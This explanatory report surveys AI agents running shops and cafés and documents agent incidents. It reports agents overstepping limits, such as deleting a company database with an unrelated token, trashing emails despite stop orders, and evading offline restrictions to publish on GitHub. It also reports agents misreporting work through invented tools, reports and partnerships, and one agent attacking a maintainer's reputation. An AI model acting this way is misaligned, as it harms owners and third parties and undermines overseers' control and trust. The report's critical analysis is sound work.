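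Claudius took its steepest loss when it bought a large number of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. One employee had asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others followed, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. It also gave discount codes to people who pressed for them, and gave away some items, including a cube.

An employee asked Claudius why it offered Anthropic staff a 25 per cent discount when they were nearly all of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced that it would eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Evaluators who stopped the test at the announcement would have concluded that the agent had learned from its mistake.

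On 31 March, Claudius invented a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs. When a real employee told it that no such person existed, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service and said that it had signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the family in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff.

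Claudius then identified the date as 1 April. Its notes from that day describe a meeting with Anthropic security that never happened. According to the notes, Claudius was told at the meeting that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. It gave staff this explanation and went back to running the shop.

Anthropic does not know what caused the episode or how Claudius recovered. Parts of the set-up were deceptive, since Claudius believed it was using email when it was on Slack, but nobody has shown that this was the cause. For an owner, the recovery is almost as worrying as the delusion, because the shop returned to normal with a false entry in the notes Claudius relied on to know its past.

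Anthropic suspected that Claudius did poorly mainly because it lacked proper business tools and because its training as a helpful assistant made it too quick to agree with customers. The lack of tools is much easier to fix than the tendency to agree.

### Better tools and an artificial manager

The second phase used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claudius also got a customer and order tracker, an inventory that always showed what it had paid for each item, a web browser, a way to set reminders, and payment links for collecting money before ordering. It still needed a person to pay for every purchase. The business added a second machine in San Francisco and new ones in New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

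One of the most effective changes Anthropic made was to prompt Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering requests for new products. In the first phase, Claudius had answered immediately, with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. With the check, prices went up and waits got longer, but the quotes were realistic. Anthropic compares this to bureaucracy, which gives an organisation a memory of earlier mistakes. The check probably worked because it gave Claudius the supplier's real price just before it had to answer. Claudius had always had a general instruction to make a profit, but that gave it no number to weigh against what the customer wanted.

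Anthropic also put a second agent, Seymour Cash, in charge of Claudius as chief executive, to set targets and approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of free items halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these gave up the full price of an item, where a discount gave up only part of it. Cash refused over a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic concludes that the business may have started making money despite Cash's management.

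Claudius and Cash ran on the same model, which Anthropic blames for their shared blind spots. A customer's story that persuaded Claudius would probably persuade another copy of the same model with a different job title. Doug and Mira made a similar mistake in the February trial when they treated their agreement as extra evidence. Cash also made an arithmetic error in a message to Claudius. It put the quarter's revenue at $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000 but gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25, which is about $64 too low.

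The two agents sometimes talked all night, and staff would find in the morning that a business discussion had turned into hours of mutual congratulation about "eternal transcendence". Firmer prompts eventually stopped this. Nobody had asked these agents to keep talking, whereas in the February trial a researcher had to tell Ash and Flux to do so.

A third agent, Clothius, designed and ordered T-shirts, hats and other branded goods, and it did much better than Cash. Anthropic thinks this was partly because the roles were clearly separate. Clothius had its own tools and products, and Claudius could concentrate on food and drink. Adding an agent seems to have helped when the new agent did different work, but not when it had to review the decisions of a copy of itself.

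### Onions, a guard and an election

A product engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and Cash saw no problem. Cash proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with the two sides settling any difference from the market price later. Then another employee told them that the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law, bans this kind of contract, and Cash cancelled it.

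On another occasion, an employee reported seeing people take items from the refrigerator without paying. Claudius asked what was missing so that it could message the thieves, although nobody had identified them. It then tried to hire the employee as a security officer at $10 an hour. This was well below California's minimum wage, and Claudius had no authority to employ anyone. When a colleague pointed this out, it replied that the chief executive would have to approve the job.

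Cash, the chief executive, nearly lost its position in a vote about its name. Someone called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". Another employee claimed, without evidence, that their whole part of the organisation had voted for it, and Claudius accepted this. The employee then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", and Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected chief executive. The people running the experiment had to reinstate Cash.

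Few human shopkeepers would know about the onion law, so that mistake is more forgivable than the other two, though a person might have questioned why an office snack shop was trading onions. The agents stopped in the onion and hiring cases only because a colleague who knew better happened to be reading the channel, which a shop that deals with strangers cannot count on.

Anthropic attributes the fall in unwise discounts partly to better prompts and partly to its staff growing tired of asking for them. It put a machine in the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal* so that reporters, who had not grown tired, could attack the set-ups from both phases. They quickly manipulated the agent, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026). Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that they talked it into giving away its entire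 stock, and the business went bankrupt. Neither account separates the two set-ups, so it is unclear how much longer the improved one lasted. The result suggests that some of the profit in Anthropic's office depended on customers no longer pressing for discounts.

By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, where six models had served more than 500 people and taken over $14,000 in sales. The company says in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that no agent had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly intervened.

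One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, declared a "happy hour" during which everything cost $1. It accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck at that price and sold one customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. The agent did not calculate what the goods would cost until a customer asked whether the business could afford this. It then arrived at a figure of about $493,345, against $40 in revenue. It asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the orders, which avoided most of the losses.

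Some agents also made things up to satisfy whoever was asking. An agent on OpenAI's GPT-5 said that it used a tool to fill an Amazon shopping cart for a human to approve. It had no such tool, but when an Andon Labs founder challenged it, it repeated the claim and gave the tool a name and a list of inputs. Another agent, on OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss-20b, looked for a monthly safety inspection report, the kind of document an owner would use to check that all was well. No report existed, so the agent invented the findings and a link. It also said that it had emailed the document, although it had already noted in its written reasoning that it could not send email.

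These trials exposed the same weakness as Ash's case. The Slack connection gave the agents only a user's name, so someone was able to copy an Andon Labs employee's profile and persuade an agent to resell Apple laptops for $5 each. No order went out, because a person had to approve the final purchase. Human review also stopped an email from an agent asking the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to license its algorithms to a vending machine business. The losses in these trials are therefore lower than they would have been if the agents had held the company's credit card.

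### The AI Village

The AI Village tested a wider range of work. Each agent had its own computer, internet access, a Google account and a place in a shared chat, according to Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* From April to December 2025, the organisers gave 19 models a total of 16 goals, each with 20 to 80 hours of running time. The agents worked two hours each weekday at first and four or more by the end.

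The agents kept their memories between goals, but every goal ended after a few weeks and the organisers chose the next one, so no single job lasted nine months. This makes the Village better evidence about long projects than about standing authority.

| Goal | What the agents achieved | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Raise money for charity | About $2,000 | People took an active part in the chat |
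| Hold a live event | 23 people came to Dolores Park in San Francisco | People took an active part in the chat |
| Sell merchandise | About $200 in sales | The organisers closed the chat to people midway |
| Run an experiment on human participants | 39 participants | The design had no control condition |
| Build a readership on Substack | 98 subscribers in a week for the most popular blog | Village viewers often served as the audience |
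| Win a chess tournament | Some games ended in checkmate | The winners of those games used a chess program, Stockfish |

These are modest results for so many hours, but they are real ones, and the later ones came with little human help.

Some agents met the wording of a goal but missed its purpose. Gemini 3 Pro had to reduce an inbox to zero unread or waiting messages, so it archived every email at once. Doing the same to a customer service mailbox would leave many customers without a reply.

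False information spread easily between the agents. While they were organising the event, OpenAI's o3 claimed to have a contact list of 93 people. The list did not exist, but the other agents believed the claim and each spent more than eight hours searching for it. After months of similar trouble, the organisers removed o3 from the Village. When they gave a single agent some of the same goals, it was usually about as effective as the whole group.

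The most serious failure affected people outside the project. Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails promoting a website on poverty benefits and an online game. Most contained invented claims about partnerships with charities or how many people had adopted the game. Only a few dozen arrived, because the agents had made up the other addresses. While working on a later goal, agents sent thank-you emails that some recipients regarded as spam. The organisers have since told the agents not to send unsolicited messages.

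Tekofsky and her colleagues searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning for signs of deliberate deception. They found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate something and then did it. This count does not include the false claims that agents often made without any such intention in their reasoning. An owner who monitors an agent's reasoning for plans to deceive would miss those claims.

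Gemini 2.5 Pro kept clicking the wrong part of the screen while trying to list a product for sale, and it recorded the failures in its memory as faults in the system. Because it reread these notes, it expected another fault when the next click failed. It spent most of two weeks this way and published a plea for help from a "trapped AI". The Village ran only one copy of each model, so nobody knows whether a fresh copy would have drawn the same conclusion. The case at least shows how an agent can get worse at its job over time if it records a wrong diagnosis early and keeps rereading it.

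Models from late 2025 did much better than those from the spring. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 15 chess matches and built 18 exhibits for an online museum, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 completed eight matches and built eight exhibits. GPT-5.2 did not invent budgets or leave its tasks to work on spreadsheets, as o3 had, but it came out in December and so had only a few weeks in which to make such mistakes. Tekofsky also observes that the newer agents often became less effective once they had done the obvious tasks.

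### A store and a café

Andon Labs had moved on to larger businesses within a year of the first vending machine, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*. It opened Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco, in April 2026. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate credit card and the job of running the shop and its staff. The founders say they expect such businesses to come anyway and would rather run the first ones themselves and record what happens.

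Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, interviewed about twenty people by phone or video call and hired staff. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* lists some of Luna's early mistakes. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them up for sale. It picked a painter in Afghanistan to paint the shopfront. The day after the opening, it lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in.

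Luna also lost track of the attendance policy it had written soon after opening. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for relevant rules and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna found the policy and recommended dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out. Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, said a human manager would probably have acted much sooner.

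In July, an employee told Luna they would be half an hour late and then opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna answered "no stress, get here safe" and logged it as no issue. By then Luna had moved from Sonnet 4.6 to the newer Claude Fable 5, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). Sources disagree about how lenient Luna was in general. The Next Web reports months of progressive warnings and extra training for the employee Luna dismissed, while etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that Luna gave no warnings over 27 late arrivals. The two reports may cover different people or periods.

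Each of Luna's replies, taken alone, would have been reasonable for a kind manager to write. The failure lay in the whole series, so a test of Luna on a single shift would have missed it. The policy was still in storage, and Luna found it as soon as Andon Labs told it to look, but nothing had prompted it to look before then. A simple program that counted late arrivals and sent Luna the policy after the third would probably have been enough.

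The shop has not made a profit. etailment reports that after five months it had earned about $20,000, spent about the same on AI, and had a little over $60,000 of its budget left. On those figures, the shop has spent about $60,000 in total. Five months' rent and the AI bill would account for $57,500 of that, leaving almost nothing for stock and wages. Andon Labs probably pays some of the costs separately, in which case the true loss is larger than the fall in the budget.

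Customers have to order from Luna through a telephone in the shop. When two doctors from a Boston hospital tried to buy something in June, Luna was offline, and the employee on duty had no authority to take their money. The doctors spent about two weeks exchanging emails with Luna over broken payment links and contradictory instructions. The Next Web reports that the mugs they finally received were broken.

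Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm in April, run by an agent called Mona that used Google's Gemini. In its first week, Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff pointed this out, it suggested using a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. It also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Willison (2026) relays both stories from Andon Labs. A barista interviewed in Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* liked his salary but said Mona messaged him at night, forgot his holiday requests and regularly asked him to pay for supplies himself. By early May, the café had taken in more than $5,700 and had less than $5,000 of its original budget left, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026).

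Mona's lapses resemble Luna's even though the two agents run on models from different companies, which makes the lapses less likely to be specific to Claude. But Andon Labs set up both agents, and its software may have contributed to the lapses in each.

### How much people helped

Sources disagree about how independently Luna runs Andon Market. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, claims that Luna makes most of its dozens of daily decisions without a human and asks "the Board" when it gets stuck. But Moneywise reports that Andon Labs staff approve significant purchases, and etailment reports that they have stepped in several times because Luna did not reliably follow employment law. The Next Web says that every important decision so far has followed a prompt from a person. A shop assistant quoted by Slashdot said he almost felt he was running the store alongside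 an AI with a checklist. He sometimes ignores Luna's requests because he does not want to leave the shop floor unattended.

These accounts can all be roughly true if Luna makes many small decisions by itself and people make or prompt the few that matter. A log of every human intervention would settle whether this is so. Without one, nobody outside Andon Labs can estimate how long the shop would last if the company stopped watching it. Luna's own account is the weakest evidence, because agents in these trials often reported things that had not happened.

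Andon Labs also has reasons to seek publicity for the shop. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except marketing. In September, the company announced Pion, a platform that lets other people hand their businesses to agents. It therefore has an interest in showing that agents can run companies, though it also publishes failures that suggest otherwise.

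Anthropic's results are hard to interpret for a different reason. The company changed Claudius's model, tools, instructions and colleagues over the same months, and admits that there was no clean break between the two phases. Customers also lost interest in tricking the agent, so it is impossible to tell how much each change contributed to the better results. There was no comparable shop run by a human, either. Many new shops lose money in their first five months, and a person running this one might have too. Lapses such as the forgotten attendance policy are therefore better evidence about the agent than the shop's accounts.

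Customers of Andon Labs' office machines tried to trick the agents several times a day, far more often than customers of an ordinary shop would. Unlike real fraudsters, who would try less often but keep the money, they were mostly doing it for fun, and their colleagues explained the law to the agent when a joke went too far.

### Short trades without human approval

In December 2025, Anthropic let agents buy and sell its employees' belongings for a week. Each of the 69 participants had a budget of $100, and Claude briefly interviewed them about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how they liked to bargain. Their agents then posted offers on Slack, haggled and closed deals without asking for approval. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in the version of the market that counted, after which the participants met and handed over the goods.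 On average, they rated the deals as fair, and 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service.

This trial went far better than the shops did, with less supervision while the agents worked. Each deal was a bounded task that ended when two agents agreed on a price, and both owners could see what they had got. An agent did not have to remember a policy from three months earlier. A bad bargain usually cost its owner little, since the median price was $12. One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, but the mistake did not affect any other trade.

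The real market is not directly comparable to the shops, because its agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5, a better model than any that Anthropic names for Project Vend, and Anthropic had not set it up to be especially competitive or hostile. Even so, one agent falsely told another that it had been busy moving into a new home. Because the setting was harmless, the invented detail did no damage, and the two agents arranged for one employee to spend a day with another's dog.

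Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market in which no goods changed hands. In two of them, it randomly gave some participants a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku agents each completed about two fewer deals than Opus agents. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. One broken bicycle sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

The participants hardly noticed the difference between the two models, giving their deals nearly identical fairness ratings. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of these markets and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Participants could see what their agents had bought and sold, but had no way of knowing what a better agent would have got. These agents traded without human approval, and Anthropic says in a footnote that it does not think agents in the real world should do so.

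## Incident reports from people and companies using agents

Andon Labs and the organisers of the AI Village expected mistakes and watched for them. Ordinary owners usually don't, so most of what the public knows about their agents' failures comes from what they post afterwards. Two accounts from 2026 are detailed enough to reconstruct what happened. Summer Yue's agent deleted emails she had told it to leave alone, and a coding agent deleted the database that Jer Crane's company depended on.

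### Summer Yue's inbox

Yue is director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where she works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. An OpenClaw agent had managed a test inbox for her for weeks and, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, did well enough to gain her trust. In February 2026 she set it to work on her real inbox. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to."

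The agent worked through a mail program that could move messages to the trash, and it could run commands without her approval. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, reproduces her posts and describes her screenshot of the chat. In it, the agent writes a command labelled "Nuclear option" to trash everything older than 15 February that is not on its list of emails to keep. In another comment, it plans to keep looping until everything old is gone.

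Yue was following this on her phone. At 6:00 pm she asked what was going on, at 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", and at 6:02 and 6:03 she told the agent to stop. It carried on, and she had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it.

Read-only access to the mailbox would have been enough for the job she had in mind and would have prevented the agent from deleting anything. Stopping the agent was a separate problem. Her messages were ordinary text, which had no effect unless the model read and followed them. OpenClaw has a stop command that the software itself carries out, but few people would remember its syntax while their emails were being deleted, and none of the messages in the screenshot used it.

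Yue thinks that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and that the summary left out her instruction. This would explain why the same setup had worked on a small inbox. Confirming it would require the text in the model's context window when it began deleting, because models sometimes ignore instructions that are still in the context window. Compaction doesn't easily explain why the agent ignored her later messages, since she sent them after the deletions had begun. Those messages may have been waiting in a queue for the agent to finish.

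The lasting damage was probably small. Gmail keeps trashed messages for 30 days, and archived ones stay in the account, so Yue could have retrieved most of what the agent removed.

### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

Crane's company, PocketOS, makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent was doing a routine task in its staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes away from real customers. The agent was part of Cursor, a code editor, and ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted the next day, describes these steps:

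1. The agent came across a credential mismatch, meaning that some login details did not match.
2. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It searched for an API token, which works like a password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains.
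4. It used the token to send Railway a single deletion request. The volume held PocketOS's live database, which disappeared along with the backups stored beside it.

The deletion took nine seconds. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that no longer had any record of them. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

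Crane's written rules for the agent included one against guessing. The agent later quoted another that forbade "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git is a program for tracking versions of code, so the rule does not literally cover a request to a hosting company, though a sensible employee would have seen that it applied in spirit. In ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, an interviewer who had Crane show the rules on screen describes a broader ban on destructive commands, which would more clearly cover the request.

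Crane had not meant to let the agent delete the database, but his token allowed it. Railway gave anyone who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to change their mind, but the older route that the agent used deleted the volume immediately.

Crane's post ends with PocketOS running on a backup that was three months old. Many people know only this version, but Railway recovered the data that weekend. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives the company's side, which differs from Crane's first account on several points:

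| Subject | Crane, 25 April | Railway, 28 April |
|---|---|---|
| Lost data | Three months of reservations and new customers are gone | The customer has all its data back |
| Backups | Railway stored them in the deleted volume, so they went with it | They only looked unavailable on the website, and Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site |
| Tokens | Every token gives full access | Narrower tokens existed, but this one had the widest access |
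| Delay before deletion | None | None at the time; Railway has since added 48 hours |

Crane confirmed the recovery, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full". It is therefore wrong to cite PocketOS as a case of permanent data loss, although the customers did lose a weekend.

How quickly Railway acted is less clear. In the ABC News report *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, Leib (2026) quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, restored the data within 30 minutes of finding out. But in the first post, Crane describes alerting Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion and quotes a reply from him, but also complains that Cooper has not responded publicly. Cooper counts the 30 minutes from when he connected with Crane, on the Sunday.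 PocketOS was without its recent data for about two days.

Crane and Railway are both partly right about the tokens. Crane was wrong that they all gave full access, because Railway offered tokens limited to one project or to one environment within a project. But Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious, and none of the three kinds he lists is limited by type of action. Crane needed a token to manage web domains, presumably those of his live service, and a token limited to that service might still have been able to delete its database.

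Both sides say the agent found a token on disk and used it to delete a live volume nobody had asked it to touch, and that nothing delayed the request. These points are fairly reliable because the two sides had opposing interests that weekend.

A 48-hour delay helps only if somebody notices in time, so Abdelwahab's claim that the problem "can't happen moving forward" is too strong. PocketOS noticed almost immediately. But if an agent with standing authority over a company's archive deleted a folder that nobody opened for a month, the owner would discover the loss long after the delay ended.

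### Confessions and apologies

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. The agent quoted the rule against guessing, wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and listed the principles it had violated. Crane put this confession in his headline and presented it as the agent "on the record, in writing".

The confession does not establish what caused the deletion. A model asked "why did you do that?" writes a plausible answer from whatever is in its context window. If the session log is there, the model can list its commands correctly, but it has to construct the reasons for them afterward, much as an outsider reading the log would. An angry question from an owner also makes an apology very likely, whatever the cause was.

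ServiceNow's interviewer reports that programmers argued for days over whether Crane had asked his question in the original session. The answer matters because a model in a new session would have had only the information that Crane gave it or that it could find in the files.

Most of the PocketOS account doesn't depend on the agent's confession, because Railway confirms the token, the command and the target. The agent's supposed belief that it was deleting a staging volume does depend on it. The Verge's brief item *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* warns readers to be sceptical of details that the chatbot reported about itself, and the warning applies most to this one. Clearer labels might have prevented the deletion if the agent really confused staging with production, but they would probably have done little if it never considered which environment the volume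 belonged to.

Yue's agent also apologised. When she asked whether it remembered her instruction to wait, it said that it did and that it had violated the instruction. Its claim to remember is hardly evidence against her theory that compaction had removed the instruction, because her question had just told the agent what the instruction was.

An agent's account of a failure can also mislead its owner about whether the damage can be undone. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code. He reported on X that the agent had deleted a live database even though he had told it to make no changes. The agent wrote that it had panicked, and told him that he could not roll the database back to an earlier state. Lemkin tried anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company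 would separate test databases from live ones, which would have put Lemkin's live data out of the agent's reach.

### Small jobs with wide access

In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. While he was away, the agent left a message that it had accidentally deleted his final syllabus for the autumn and a set of class notes from 2023, and had not restored them. According to NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead*, the agent added that it had found one wrong page reference, 485 instead of 484, but had not corrected it.

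Baude recovered everything from Dropbox, which keeps earlier versions of files. The agent's report helped him because it named the missing files and suggested looking in Dropbox. Its explanation of the deletion is less useful because, without the commands the agent ran, nobody can tell whether it mistyped a file name or decided to clear some space. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* treats the case as milder than PocketOS because this agent seems to have deleted the files by accident, not on its own initiative, but that explanation came from the agent.

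A developer had described a larger loss in September. He had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to rebuild a mirror, or duplicate, of a project he was working on. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports that the existing script could not refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own clean-up script. The new script had a safeguard for folders that were links to other locations, but the safeguard did not cover the folders nested below them. The script deleted 55,550 files, 7,332 from an older copy and 48,218 from the live project.

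The deletion also destroyed the project's version history, and the developer admitted that he had not been using GitHub properly, so he had no other copy to restore. His account is the least well supported of these because it comes from a since-deleted Reddit post. The technical detail makes it believable, but nobody else has confirmed it, whereas Railway confirmed the PocketOS account.

None of these jobs gave an agent standing authority, and renumbering pages is a very short task that is easy to check. The agents still failed because they could change files or systems unrelated to the job. An agent that could write only to a copy of Baude's old notes could not have deleted his current syllabus. A short task is therefore safe to delegate only if the agent's permissions are as narrow as the task, but owners often give an agent all the access they have themselves.

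How much each owner lost depended mainly on whether there was a copy the agent could not reach. Baude had one at Dropbox, Railway had one that Crane did not know about, and the developer had none.

### A television series that an agent may not have deleted

In October 2026, the Swedish channel TV4 postponed a new season of the reality show *The Challenge* from 22 November to 2027 because the edited material had disappeared. The newspaper Aftonbladet, citing anonymous sources, reported that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the finished season. One source said several hundred days of work were lost.

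*ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, a Russian-language report in The Insider, describes how TV4's explanation changed. A spokesman first cited a technical fault, and the channel said it knew nothing about any AI. Its programme director then denied that an agent had acted independently, but added that most production companies now use AI and that the main problem was Mastiff's failed backup. TV4 later announced that its investigation had found a "human factor" at Mastiff, not AI. Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment.

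On 14 October, Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) treated the AI explanation as disputed. Five days later, the trade publication TVBEurope reported TV4's denial in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026).

TV4 has an interest in how the story looks, and it has kept the details of its investigation private. Its early hedging about an agent acting "independently" leaves room for suspicion. The opposing account comes from unnamed people in one newspaper, who may have been repeating office gossip. Unless someone publishes the server's logs, the case should not count as an agent failure. Both sides agree that the backup failed and the raw footage survived, so the producers can edit the season again.

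The Tom's Hardware headline *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* attributes the deletion to an agent, although the article includes TV4's finding. When the same site covered Baude's files in November, it still listed the television edit among earlier agent incidents, using the word "reportedly" but not mentioning the denial.

### Agents that acted on other people

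Deleting data mostly harms the owner or the owner's customers, but in February 2026 an OpenClaw agent harmed someone who had never agreed to deal with it. The agent, which used the name crabby-rathbun, had submitted a code change to Matplotlib, a free program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the program, rejected the change because the project wanted a human contributor. The agent then published a blog post that said "Judge the code, not the coder," attacked Shambaugh by name and accused him of prejudice.

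Shambaugh found this amusing and alarming. Willison quotes his summary: "an AI attempted to bully its way into your software by attacking my reputation". Maintainers decide what goes into programs that many people use, so an agent that could wear them down with personal attacks might get bad code accepted, though that did not happen here. The agent posted an apology, but Willison noted that it still seemed to be submitting code to other projects and blogging about them, and he could not tell whether its owner was paying attention.

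Shambaugh later published a statement from an anonymous person who claimed to run the agent and said they had supervised it very little and had not told it to write the post. They also shared its character file, which included instructions to hold strong opinions and not to back down when it was right. If the statement is genuine, the owner asked for the temperament behind the attack without ordering the attack itself. But an anonymous owner has good reason to blame the agent, and outsiders cannot rule out that a person suggested the post.

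This agent came closer to having standing authority than the ones that deleted files, since it worked across many projects with no set end. It did harm using only its permission to publish, which an owner might not consider dangerous. A person approving each post would have caught the problem, but the agent would have lost the independence that its owner apparently wanted.

Agence France-Presse (AFP) reported a milder case the same month. Jack Luo, a computer science student, had set up an OpenClaw agent to explore what it could do and to join websites for agents. Without his explicit direction, it created a profile for him on MoltMatch, an experimental dating site where agents look for matches on their owners' behalf. Luo's instructions were arguably broad enough to cover creating a dating profile, but he felt that this one misrepresented him. AFP also found a profile that used photographs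 of a Malaysian model without her consent. She had no agent, so another person or their agent must have used her pictures.

### What incident counts leave out

Several organisations collect cases like these. The AI Incident Database, which catalogues reported harms involving AI, lists PocketOS as incident 1469, based on three reports, and notes that Railway helped to recover the data. The OECD, an intergovernmental body, has its own monitor. Its entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), has an AI-generated summary that still lists "significant data loss" as an outcome. The entry dates from 27 April, so its sources probably predate the news that the data had been recovered.

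These collections are useful for finding cases and seeing what kinds of failure occur. They can't show how often agents fail, because they don't record the runs in which nothing went wrong. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. Even if all of them are genuine, the failure rate would be alarming if they came from ten thousand runs and very low if they came from a billion. Cyera also benefits from a high count, because it sells a product called Agent Guardian.

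Dramatic cases are more likely to become public. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days, according to Leib, and Baude's had over two million. A post about an agent that renumbered some pages correctly would have had very few. Other failures stay hidden, because a company that loses data without its customers noticing has good reason to keep quiet. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so the published cases can't be used to estimate, even roughly, how common such failures are.

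People who report these incidents usually have something at stake. Crane was in a dispute with his supplier and had contacted lawyers. He wrote much more about the faults of Cursor and Railway than about his own decision to keep a powerful token in an ordinary file and rely on one company for both data and backups. Railway used its account of the recovery to promote its tools for agents. Reporters also make mistakes. Leib's article, for example, describes Cursor as Railway's product, although another company makes it.

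ServiceNow, a business software company, argues that the model in the PocketOS case "didn't fail" and that the systems around it did. It then recommends its own product for controlling agents. But the loss required both the missing limits in those systems and the model's decision to delete a volume nobody had mentioned, using a credential it had not been given for that purpose.

Fortune (2026) reports a similar pitch from ServiceNow to investors. One of its executives cited a forecast by the research firm Gartner that 40 per cent of agent projects will fail by 2027, and blamed poor governance. Gartner, which published the forecast in 2025, also blamed rising costs and unclear business value, which ServiceNow's product would not fix. The same article mentions in one sentence that an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user data, but omits what the agent was told to do and what access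 it had. Without those details, the case can be counted, but other owners cannot tell which limit was missing.

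## Investigations of agents that exceeded their authority at AI developers

Owners who lose data to an agent often have little more than a chat transcript to explain the loss, but AI developers have a log of every command and usually the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working out what to do next. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used these records to reconstruct how agents they were running had acted on other people's systems.

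Nearly all of these agents were being tested on their hacking ability, with some of the usual safeguards turned off. They were instructed to attack something, so only their attacks on systems outside the test need explaining.

### An agent that published its results

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the mildest case, which involved a model that the company had built to work unattended for very long periods and was trying out internally. An agent running on the model had to improve a result on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the agent to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The agent found a real improvement, spent an hour getting past the restrictions meant to keep it offline,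 and published the result on GitHub.

OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already read it. Six later records cite it, including one by a Claude agent that another company was testing. The leak did little harm, but unlike the trashing of Summer Yue's emails, it could not be reversed.

The two sets of instructions conflicted, which is partly a fault in the set-up. But the owner's instruction was explicit, and a restriction also blocked the agent's upload. A person in that position would probably have asked. Earlier models had given up at this point, so they kept to the rule at least partly because they were less persistent. An owner who has watched an older agent respect a limit for months therefore has only weak evidence that its replacement will do the same.

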